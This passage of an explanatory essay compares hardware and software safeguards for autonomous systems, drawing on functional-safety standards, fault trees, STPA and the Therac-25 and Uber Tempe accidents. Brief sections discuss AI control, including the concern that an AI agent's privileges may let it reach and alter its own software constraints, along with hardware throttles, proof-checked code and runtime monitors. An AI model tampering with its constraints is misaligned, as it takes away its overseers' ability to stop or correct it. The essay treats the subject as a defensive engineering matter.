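# Hardware and software as safeguards for controllable autonomous systems

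## What a safeguard is, and how hardware and software fail

A safeguard is a part of a system meant to prevent or limit harm when the main controller fails. Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose their own actions for some stretch of time without a person approving each one. Their safeguards include relief valves, switches that cut the power when someone opens a gate, programs that check a robot arm's speed against a limit, and circuits on a chip that block unsigned code. Engineers call the study of such devices functional safety. The field developed in process plants, railways and heavy machinery, and people who work on AI have recently begun to borrow from it.

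Safeguards exist to keep a system controllable, which means that people, or a mechanism acting for them, can stop, limit or correct it from outside the main controller in time to prevent harm. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, defines controllability more broadly, as a bound on the system's actions in every state it can reach. But the survey also proposes to measure controllability partly by how quickly the hardware interlocks respond.

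Some people would rely mainly on hardware for this assurance, and others on software shown to be correct. Still others think choosing between them makes little sense, because hardware and software protect people only when engineers design them together. Part of this disagreement is real and part comes from imprecise terms, so it helps to define the terms using a simple machine.

### A motor with two protections

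An electric motor drives a conveyor belt. It draws about 10 amps when running normally and up to 28 amps for a few seconds at each start. Its windings can carry 20 amps indefinitely, but above that they heat up until the insulation burns. A fuse and a program protect the motor. The fuse is a strip of metal in the supply line that melts when the current passes 30 amps. The program runs on a small computer beside the motor and reads a current meter a thousand times a second. If the reading exceeds 20 amps, the program cuts the supply by opening a relay (an electrically operated switch). It ignores the meter for the first ten seconds after each start so that the starting surge doesn't trigger it.

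Much of the vocabulary for such a machine comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety across industries. The standard's volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. The fuse and the program both carry out the safety function of cutting the supply when the current is too high, but neither protects a worker who reaches under the belt. That hazard needs a separate safety function, usually provided by an interlock, a device or check that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, a contact on the belt's guard can keep the motor from starting while the guard is off.

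A safe state is a condition in which the system does no harm. For the conveyor motor, this is standstill, which can be reached by cutting the power. But if the same motor is on a hoist with a load in the air, cutting the power may drop the load. Under the IEC definition, a safe state in some situations lasts only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. Many intuitions about fuses and kill switches don't hold for such equipment, because a fuse can only cut the supply.

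The trusted base is everything, hardware and software, that must work correctly for a safety claim to hold. The claim "the fuse will cut the supply above 30 amps" depends on the metal strip, the holder, the person who chose the rating, and nobody having clipped a thick wire across the terminals to keep the line running. The claim "the program will cut the supply above 20 amps" depends on the meter, the wiring, the converter that turns a voltage into a number, the processor, the memory, the clock, the compiler, the program itself, the relay, and the relay's power supply. The IEC similarly counts sensors, power supplies and actuators as part of the safety-related system. A software safeguard therefore always has hardware in its trusted base. The fuse has no software in its trusted base, which is rather unusual among what people now call hardware safeguards.

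### Random and systematic failure

The IEC sorts failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure results from degradation in a part and occurs at an unpredictable time, but the rate over many parts is steady, so engineers can quantify it. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, typically a human mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operation. Only changing the design or the procedure removes it. Replacing the failed unit usually doesn't help, because the new unit contains the same mistake, and recreating the conditions can reproduce the failure.

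In IEC's scheme, random failures happen only in hardware, but systematic failures happen in both hardware and software. Suppose the person who ordered the fuses misread the motor's data sheet and bought 50-amp fuses for the whole production run. Every fuse is in perfect condition, but every motor lacks its second protection between 30 and 50 amps. Chips are more prone to systematic failures than fuses because a processor is an intricate design, much closer to a program than to a strip of metal. If the multiplying circuit in the motor's computer has a design error that affects certain inputs, every copy of that chip turns the same voltage into the same wrong current, so checking the result against a second computer with the same chip would not reveal the error.

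Software does not wear out, and IEC remarks that people can modify it but not maintain it. But the hardware it runs on does wear out. The program keeps its limit of 20 amps in memory as a string of bits, 00010100. If radiation or a failing memory cell flips the second bit from the left, the string becomes 01010100, which is 84. The motor can then draw 60 amps without a trip. The source code is still correct, so reviewing it would not reveal the fault. This is a random hardware failure, though it would look like a software fault to anyone watching the machine.

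Neural networks roughly fit the scheme too. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Putting Limits On What AI Systems Can Do*, Ty Garibay of the chip company Mythic observes that a network can be "incorrect correctly". A network trained to label a certain cat picture as a dog will do so every time, even on a processor that works perfectly. That looks like a systematic failure, but there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to fix.

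Random and systematic failures call for different remedies. Duplication works well against random failure, because two worn parts seldom give out together. It is nearly useless against systematic failure, where the designer needs a different means of performing the same function, such as the fuse alongside the program instead of a second copy of the program. IEC calls this diversity. Self-checks can also miss systematic failures. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, the diagnostics in a single-channel controller may not cover every possible problem, including physical faults, software errors, mistaken requirements and damp entering the cabinet.

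### What "primary" can mean

The primary safeguard is the one that the safety claim mainly depends on. In practice, people use the phrase in at least four senses, and for the motor these do not all refer to the same safeguard.

Someone may mean the safeguard that acts first. Once the motor is running, that is the program, because it trips at 20 amps and the fuse does nothing below 30.

A safeguard can also mean the part that acts last, after everything else has gone wrong, like a fuse. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026), a design for groups of cooperating autonomous agents, gives this role to analog or embedded circuits next to the actuators. These circuits clamp movement and limit thrust independently of the layers above, which handle reasoning and coordination.

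Which safeguard contributes most to reducing the risk depends on whether one counts the overloads each safeguard stops or the harm that follows from its removal. Suppose the fuse and the program each miss one in every 1,000 overloads above 30 amps, independently of each other. The program is quicker, so over 1,000 such overloads it stops 999 and leaves one for the fuse. By the first measure, the program contributes far more. But without the program, the fuse would stop 999. Removing either one makes an unstopped overload a thousand times more likely, so by the second measure they contribute equally. Only the second measure is much use to an engineer deciding which safeguards to keep.

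Finally, "primary" can mean the part on which all the others depend. The fuse is the last part to act, but nothing depends on it in this way, whereas the program depends completely on the processor under it. In computing, the foundation is normally hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses how to govern AI models that anyone can download, treats hardware as primary in this sense when it argues that without verification in the hardware, software safeguards and institutional oversight "rest on an unverifiable foundation". Someone could accept that argument and still think the hardware should do none of the stopping.

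### Three positions

The case for putting hardware first is that software cannot override a safeguard such as a fuse, which melts whatever the code does. An attacker or a careless update can change a safeguard written in software. Worse, so can the main controller it is meant to limit, if the two share a computer. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, apply this argument to AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks on a computer by itself. An agent needs broad privileges to be useful, but it runs in the same software as its constraints, and those privileges may let it reach them. Ma and Forzani would therefore put the limit in circuits that have no interface to software. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, adds the policy argument that people can copy software for almost nothing, carry it over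 any border and alter it instantly, while the chips that advanced AI needs are scarce, expensive and easy to count.

This is a strong argument about tampering but a weaker one about everything else. A fuse works because the harm it guards against, too much current, melts the metal strip and breaks the circuit. Engineers must be able to state a limit before they can hardwire it, and if they can state it, they could generally have programmed it as well. Ma and Forzani's circuits only handle enforcement. They treat detecting a misbehaving AI as a separate research problem, requiring only that the trigger stay within the same trusted domain as the circuits. They also assume that no adversary can alter the chip. The security features Aguirre relies on use cryptography to bind hardware to software, so unlike a fuse, they have a trusted base that includes code and secret keys as well as silicon.

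Those who put software first point to the fuse's limits. The motor draws 28 amps both when it starts and when its belt jams, and its fuse, which melts only above 30, lets both pass. A slow-acting fuse could carry the short starting surge and melt if the current lasted, but its one rule is fixed at the factory. The program can apply one rule for the first ten seconds and another afterwards, and with a thermometer it could apply a third on hot days. Most of the limits that people want to place on autonomous systems also depend on conditions, such as staying out of an airspace between set hours or never exceeding a set speed when a person is within a set distance.

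Software also has the advantage of being precise enough for people to prove theorems about it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The seL4 project, which maintains a verified operating-system kernel, points out that a proof can show the absence of bugs, whereas testing only samples the inputs.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a scheme in which people write a specification, with AI help, and an AI produces code together with a formal proof that the code meets it. The AI can be opaque. A simple checker then verifies the proof, which takes little computation even when finding the proof was very hard, and only code that passes may run. The argument doesn't depend on the AI's intentions, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement.

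This position has two weaknesses. The first is that it relies on hardware to check the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro put the checking in graphics processors and other secure devices that physically cannot run code without a valid proof, so even the boldest version of the software-first position depends on trusting a chip. The second is the specification, because a flawless proof of the wrong requirement still yields a systematic failure. Tegmark and Omohundro begin with easier requirements, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, and leave requirements such as not driving humanity extinct for later. The seL4 project gives a milder warning of the same sort, that users may expect things of a kernel that the proved properties don't capture.

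The third position is co-design, in which engineers specify and analyse hardware and software together so that each guarantees the properties the other relies on. The idea comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is "a system property, not a component property". *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on the book, singles out this sentence as her basic insight. She told the trade magazine Control that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed", and that the trouble lies in the design and in how the components interact. Her argument counts against expecting any one component, hardware or software, to keep the whole system safe.

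Feng and colleagues want robots to have software that checks each planned action against physical constraints, with runtime checks and hardware safeguards behind it. A filter on a language model's text does not check whether the resulting movement respects the limits of the arm or the room, and an instruction with no harmful content can still produce a dangerous motion.

Co-design can make safeguards less independent, a risk its advocates perhaps mention too rarely. Two safeguards are independent if the failure or compromise of one does not make the failure of the other more likely, and a single team that designs both around the same assumptions can easily put the same mistake into both. It seems sensible to share the analysis but keep the mechanisms separate. Raik Brinkmann, who headed the verification firm OneSpin, told Semiconductor Engineering something close to this, that the best control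 on an AI is a second system acting as its safety mechanism. He mentions hardware and software as ways to build one and expresses no preference. A small version of such a system is a runtime monitor, a simple component that watches a complex controller and overrides it before it crosses a limit.

### From parts to losses: FMEA and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. The engineer lists every part, every way it can fail, and what each failure would cause. A few rows for the motor look like this:

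| Part | Failure | Kind | Effect | Protection left above 30 amps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | Sticks at 10 amps | Random | Program never trips | Fuse |
| Memory | Limit changes from 20 to 84 | Random | Program trips far too late | Fuse |
| Relay | Contacts weld shut | Random | Program gives the order, current flows on | Fuse |
| Fuse | Buyer orders 50-amp type | Systematic | No melting between 30 and 50 amps | Program |

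Even this small table shows that the motor has only one safeguard between 20 and 30 amps, where "fuse" in the last column becomes "nothing", so it was wrong to describe the motor as having two across that range. The weakness of FMEA is that it considers failures one at a time, and a system with two safeguards usually needs two failures to do harm.

A fault tree handles combinations. It starts from the loss and works down. Put at the top "a 60-amp overload continues until the windings burn". For that to happen the fuse must fail and the program must fail, so the two branches meet at an AND gate. The program's branch divides again at an OR gate, since any one of several faults is enough. Say the meter fails in 4 of every 10,000 overloads, the computer in 1 and the relay in 5. For small probabilities an OR gate adds, which gives 10 in 10,000, or one in 1,000. Let the fuse also fail once in 1,000.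 An AND gate multiplies:

P(both fail) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is once in a million overloads, which would make two cheap safeguards look as good as one excellent one, but the figure holds only if the two failures are independent. IEC calls events dependent when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), and this can happen in many ways in real machines. Heat in the cabinet can damage both the relay and the fuse holder. A technician frustrated by stoppages can clip a wire across the fuse and also raise the limit in the program. When one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

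The usual way to bring this into the arithmetic is a fraction, β (beta), for the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause common to both. With p for the probability that one channel fails:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 5%, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 and the independent part is 0.00095², about 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the shared part, which changes the usual ideas about what to improve.

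| Arrangement | Total failures per million overloads |
|---|---|
| Two channels, fully independent | 1 |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Two channels, 5% shared, each channel twice as reliable | 25 |
| Three channels, 5% shared by all three | 50 |
| Two channels, 1% shared | 11 |

Adding a third safeguard that can fail from the same causes barely reduces the risk. Making both channels twice as reliable halves the risk, but would cut it to a quarter if the channels failed independently. Separating the channels better, so that the share of failures with a common cause falls from 5% to 1%, reduces the risk more than either change. This is the best quantitative argument for pairing different kinds of safeguard, such as a fuse and a program, but it isn't a reason to prefer one over the other.

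The result then depends on β, which is hard to know. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that no common cause could link its failure to that of any other layer in the claim. In its guidelines on applying the standard, IEC (2010) gives a method for quantifying common causes, but only those related to hardware. The calculation leaves out design mistakes that two channels share. When two copies of one program receive the same inputs, a bug that makes one fail also makes the other fail, so the β for that bug is 1.

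### Integrity levels

Whether 5 in 100,000 is good enough depends on what the motor could do to people. The IEC grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. For a function that is needed no more than about once a year, level 4 means an average failure probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 each time it is needed, and each lower level allows a probability ten times higher. In *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand give railway signalling as an example of a function that often has a level 4 requirement. By failure probability alone, the motor's pair of safeguards, at 5.1 in 100,000, would fall within level 4.

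The naive answer of one in a million is lower than IEC allows. Its 2010 definitions limit how low a failure rate anyone may claim for a safety function that a single system performs, even a system with several channels. The limit is 1 in 100,000 per demand or, for systems in constant use, one dangerous failure in a billion hours. IEC describes these limits as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present and accepts that simple ones might do better. Its 1997 example of a simple system is a few switches and relays that cut the power to an electric motor.

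As Lundteigen and Rausand note, the probability bands concern random hardware failures. IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures, such as those caused by a programmer misunderstanding a requirement, "cannot in general be quantified". It instead prescribes ways to avoid and control such faults, based on industrial experience and judgement, and allows a designer who meets all the requirements to treat the target as achieved. Level 3 therefore means that a program's developers followed the prescribed methods, not that anyone has measured it to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Arguments over whether hardware is "more reliable" than software often compare a measured failure rate with a certificate of good practice, although the two are not really comparable.

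### Losses in which nothing fails

Leveson also objects to the approach behind the numbers. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, she groups fault trees and FMEA as methods that treat safety as preventing failures. Leveson (2004) grants that event-chain models work well for physical breakdowns and fairly simple systems. Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is its working manual.

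As Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* lays it out, STPA has four steps. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses they want to avoid. They draw the control structure: who or what gives orders to what, and what information comes back. They identify unsafe control actions. Then they write scenarios that explain how each could come about. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

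- nobody and nothing provides it when the situation calls for it;
- something provides it and it causes a hazard;
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it lasts for the wrong length of time.

This applies to the motor. The main controller, which runs the conveyor, can start the motor, and an engineer has added a reasonable rule that if the belt hasn't moved for eight seconds, the controller switches the motor off and starts it again. A crate gets wedged in the idle belt overnight, and when the controller starts the motor in the morning, it stalls and draws 28 amps. After eight seconds the controller restarts it, which begins a new ten-second period in which the program doesn't check the meter. This repeats every eight seconds, so the program never checks the current. The current also never reaches the 30 amps needed to blow the fuse, and after some minutes the windings burn.

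Every part has met its specification, so FMEA has no failure to list, and the fault tree has no branch for this case because it requires both safeguards to fail. STPA reveals the problem quickly because "start" is a control action, and the analyst has to ask when providing it would be hazardous. One obvious answer is when the belt is jammed. The grace period was also the flexibility that made the program preferable to the fuse. Either a line of code that counts restarts or a temperature switch in the windings that cuts the supply directly could fix the problem.

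Researchers have recently started to apply STPA to advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that in AI systems too, every component in the loop can operate properly and the result can still be a loss. It predicts that errors of timing and duration will be especially troublesome, because an AI may act much faster than the people controlling it. One of the safety constraints in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that safeguards and oversight match or exceed the capabilities of the deployed model at all times. No fuse or program could meet that requirement by itself, because any change to the model can affect whether the requirement is met. STPA does not assign probabilities to these scenarios, so an engineer who has to show that a function meets its integrity level still needs the fault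 tree.

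## The Therac-25 and the Uber test car: independent safeguards removed

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose software took over work that hardware interlocks had done in earlier models. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the effects. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators, though they could learn little about how the manufacturer had developed the software. Their account is good evidence for keeping hardware interlocks, but they warn against drawing only that lesson.

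### One turntable and two beams

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets sweep the beam across the treatment area to spread the dose. In X-ray mode, the electrons hit a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evens out the X-rays but absorbs most of them, so the machine needs a beam current about 100 times greater than in electron mode. A turntable moves the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. Its third position holds a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam should never fire when the turntable is in that position.

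The main hazard is therefore firing the beam at X-ray current when the turntable is not in the X-ray position. AECL's Therac-20, developed with the French company CGR, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits to guard against this. It was an older machine with a computer added for convenience, and its hardware could work without the computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all those protections. Three small switches sensed the turntable's position, but they only sent a signal to the computer, and software controlled whether the beam could fire.

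A normal treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses in the accidents are estimates, some from later simulations:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but lower than in 1987 | Unknown |
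| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Fast editing |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 4,000–25,000 | Fast editing |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Counter |

### The edit that the software missed

At the cancer centre in Tyler, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. Most of her patients needed X-rays, so this was a common slip. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key a few times to keep the other values, and turned on the beam. Leveson and Turner trace what the software did in those few seconds:

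1. The program stored her first entry in two bytes of memory. One routine read the first byte, loaded the settings for an X-ray beam, and began setting the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. During those 8 seconds, a delay routine ran several times, once for each magnet. It was meant to look for edits, but it looked only while a certain flag was on, and it turned that flag off at the end of its first run. It missed any later edit.
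3. The operator corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen before the magnets were ready. Another routine, running at the same time, read the second byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. When the magnets were ready, the program checked whether the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen. It had, so the program treated data entry as complete and moved on without reading the mode again.

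The screen now showed electron mode and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam had X-ray settings. The program did not check the beam settings against the mode and turntable position. The beam fired at the high current without the target or filter in its path. Programmers call this fault a race condition because the result depends on which of two concurrent activities finishes first.

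The display then wrongly showed the operator that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered, because the beam had saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain, and a low-priority pause that she could clear with one key. She had seen many harmless pauses, so she pressed the key and the machine fired again. The room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken.

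The Therac-25 did have a check on excessive radiation, which shut off the high voltage after three consecutive high readings. The check worked, but it took 0.3 seconds, which was too slow for a beam that could deliver thousands of rads in that time.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the March accident and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put it back into service, and it killed a second patient. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that the malfunction depended on typing speed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

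### The counter that returned to zero

The January 1987 accident at Yakima came from a different fault. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it to the treatment position. While the machine waited, a setup routine ran repeatedly, each time adding one to a variable. Another routine checked the turntable only if this variable was not zero.

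The variable occupied one byte, so adding one to its maximum value of 255 reset it to zero, and the software skipped the check on every 256th run. If the setup routine ran once per 0.1-second scheduler cycle, this happened about every 26 seconds. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator gave the command just as the counter reached zero. The machine fired its full 25-million-volt beam with the mirror in the way and neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number on each run instead of adding one.

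Both faults required an operator to act within a brief window, and ordinary use rarely reveals such faults. AECL said it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that it meant 2,700 hours of use.

### The same bug in the Therac-20

The Therac-20 also contained the fault behind the Tyler accidents. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times in a week. The students edited prescriptions in unusual ways. After hearing about Tyler, Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and that the cause was the same bug as in the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, separate circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

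The same coding error ran on two different sets of hardware, which is about as close as accidents come to a controlled experiment. The comparison shows that the protective circuits stopped this fault, but it gives no evidence about the counter. The circuits also made the bug easy to ignore. Fuses had been blowing since the Chicago centre acquired its Therac-20, but nobody had traced the cause, and AECL's engineers had meanwhile reused Therac-20 routines for the Therac-25's electron mode. The Therac-20's good safety record reflected the whole machine, and its software had never had to protect patients by itself. People could have learned this earlier if they had treated the blown fuses as warnings and investigated them.

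### What AECL calculated

In March 1983, AECL made a fault tree for the Therac-25 that excluded programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. The tree included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by faulty parts or random disturbances such as alpha particles. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure. These probabilities are for random failures, but the faults at Tyler and Yakima were systematic.

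The calculations also made later accidents harder to recognise. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected a faulty position switch, changed the switch arrangement, and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". AECL conceded in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be certain of the cause. The Yakima hospital received the modified machine in September 1985, and a patient there developed striped burns that December. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed an overdose was possible, given the new safety devices and the claimed improvement. They had X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

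In a later analysis, AECL treated software more cautiously. It counted any combination of software faults as a single event, so it did not rely on one piece of software to correct an error in another. Leveson and Turner consider this reasonable, but they object to AECL's use of one generic failure rate for every software error, which they compare to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate.

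### The repairs

AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard, and demanded a full plan of correction. AECL revised its plan five times before finalizing it in July 1987. By then the second Yakima accident had convinced the FDA that software alone could not make the machine safe.

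The plan changed both hardware and software:

| Hardware | Software |
|---|---|
| A circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse, independently of the computer | A second single-pulse shutdown in the program |
| An interlock that keeps the beam off in X-ray mode unless the target and filter are in place | Corrections to the two known faults |
| A position sensor on the turntable, with a reading that the operator can see | No restart after a dose-related interruption until the operator re-enters the prescription |
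| A foot switch that the operator must hold down while certain parts move | Clearer error messages and 23 other changes |

The single-pulse circuit is the most useful of these as a general example of a safeguard. It measures the radiation regardless of which error produced it, so its designers did not have to predict the next bug. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 Yakima accident had they been in place. Those changes included this circuit, and AECL had planned them before anyone knew about the counter.

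AECL's safety analysis later called for ten further hardware changes. An outside consultant had inspected the code for electron scanning and energy selection and found no path that would make it fail, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence. For both functions, AECL added interlocks that worked without the computer.

### Why an interlock alone would not have been enough

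Leveson and Turner think it is nearly useless to name a software error as the cause of these accidents. That would leave only two remedies, perfect software or no software, and they find both too pessimistic. They also criticise the habit of fixing one bug and assuming the machine is safe, since "There is always another software bug." They list several contributing factors: weak procedures for following up incidents, overconfidence in the software, the removal of interlocks, poor software engineering, and unrealistic risk assessments. One person had written the program over several years with little documentation, reusing code from earlier models.

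The handling of incidents explains why the interlock was missing for so long. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL did not install it, and overdoses injured four more patients. In February 1986, AECL told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused the burns and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The Tyler physicist said AECL's staff told him after the March accident that they knew of no overexposures.

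The hardware also had design mistakes. While investigating the Hamilton accident, AECL found that one broken wire could give the computer an ambiguous reading of the turntable's position. The plunger that locked the turntable could also extend when the table was far out of position, which gave a second false indication. When AECL later described its new interlock circuit, the FDA noticed that the description had the "high" and "low" signals swapped. A turntable interlock would not have prevented some other hazards that the FDA found. For example, the software could replace a dose below a certain value with a different one without telling the operator.

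Still, a simple working interlock would very probably have prevented the three accidents with an established software fault, however badly AECL handled its paperwork. In all three, the beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position for its settings, which is the condition the interlock would have checked. The other causes matter because they affect whether anyone fits the interlock, checks that it works, and investigates when it trips.

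Thirty years later, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that companies were still replacing hardware protections with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained. Many engineers also still assumed that reused software was safer because it had been used before. She argues that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, as the Therac-20 had shown.

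She adds that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, which makes the Therac-25's coding errors unusual. If so, the case makes better programming look more effective at preventing accidents than it usually would be. She also reports that every software-related accident she had studied had been dismissed in an earlier probabilistic assessment. Because this record covers only accidents, it can't show how often such assessments are right.

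### The Uber crash in Tempe

The software in the self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 largely did what its designers had specified. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90 and was testing it at night in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

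| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | 45 mph | Classification changes between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | System classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | System predicts a collision and suppresses emergency braking |
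| 0.2 | 41 mph | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so she appeared to be standing still even though she had been moving steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks unless it had consistently classified them as pedestrians, which it never did for her.

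Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber reasonably wanted to avoid braking violently for hazards that did not exist, since a car that stops for no reason can cause a crash behind it. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert the operator when suppression began. If a collision was still unavoidable a second later, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

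By a rough estimate from NTSB's speed data, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began, and needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared. If it had braked at that rate immediately, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at under 20 mph instead of 39 mph. Uber's other limit ruled this out because it let deceleration increase by only 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Shortening the suppression would have helped little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit.

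### Two controllers and one brake

The Volvo came with its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with both systems on. The automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the limit of the system's pedestrian protection.

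Volvo's systems were switched off for engineering reasons. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two sets of radars worked on the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent them.

The lack of a priority rule is a problem whenever two controllers share one actuator. Suppose Uber's system steers around a cyclist without braking, while Volvo's system commands a full stop. If the brake module follows the most recent command, it may apply and release the brakes repeatedly as new messages arrive. If it always follows the command for harder braking, Volvo's system can stop the car whatever Uber's system commands, as a runtime monitor must be able to do. But then any false alarm from Volvo's system also stops the car, perhaps with another vehicle close behind. Engineers have to choose a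 rule and test it with both systems running. Connecting a second safeguard without doing so could create a new hazard of the kind STPA is meant to find.

Uber avoided the conflict by leaving its own system in sole control, but it did not replace everything it had turned off. The NTSB found that this "removed a layer of safety redundancy". The car no longer had a second, independent system for deciding when to brake. Volvo's emergency braking was itself largely software, running on sensors and computers, so the Tempe crash is little evidence of whether hardware is safer than software.

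The remaining safeguard was the operator, whom Uber expected to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel, and intervene in emergencies. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

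The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. Leveson's objection to relying on operators applies here, because Uber gave a person the job of catching rare errors and then withheld the alarm during the second when she most needed it.

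After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Fortune reported that Uber told NTSB the revised system would have recognised Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber also made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, so the two systems were not permanently incompatible. NTSB concluded that this restored a layer of protection, which matters because the improved driving software could still misjudge what was in front of the car.

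## Nuclear reactor protection: a hardwired backup to the computers

AECL and Uber each removed an independent safeguard when a computer took over its work. Reactor builders faced the same choice when computers began to be used to shut down nuclear reactors. At Sizewell B in Suffolk, they kept a second protection system with no computer in it. When a French design without such a system was later proposed for Britain, the regulator asked for one to be added. The arguments about these backups are unusually explicit because nuclear engineers have to give a figure for how often their software will fail and defend it.

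### What a trip does and what it leaves undone

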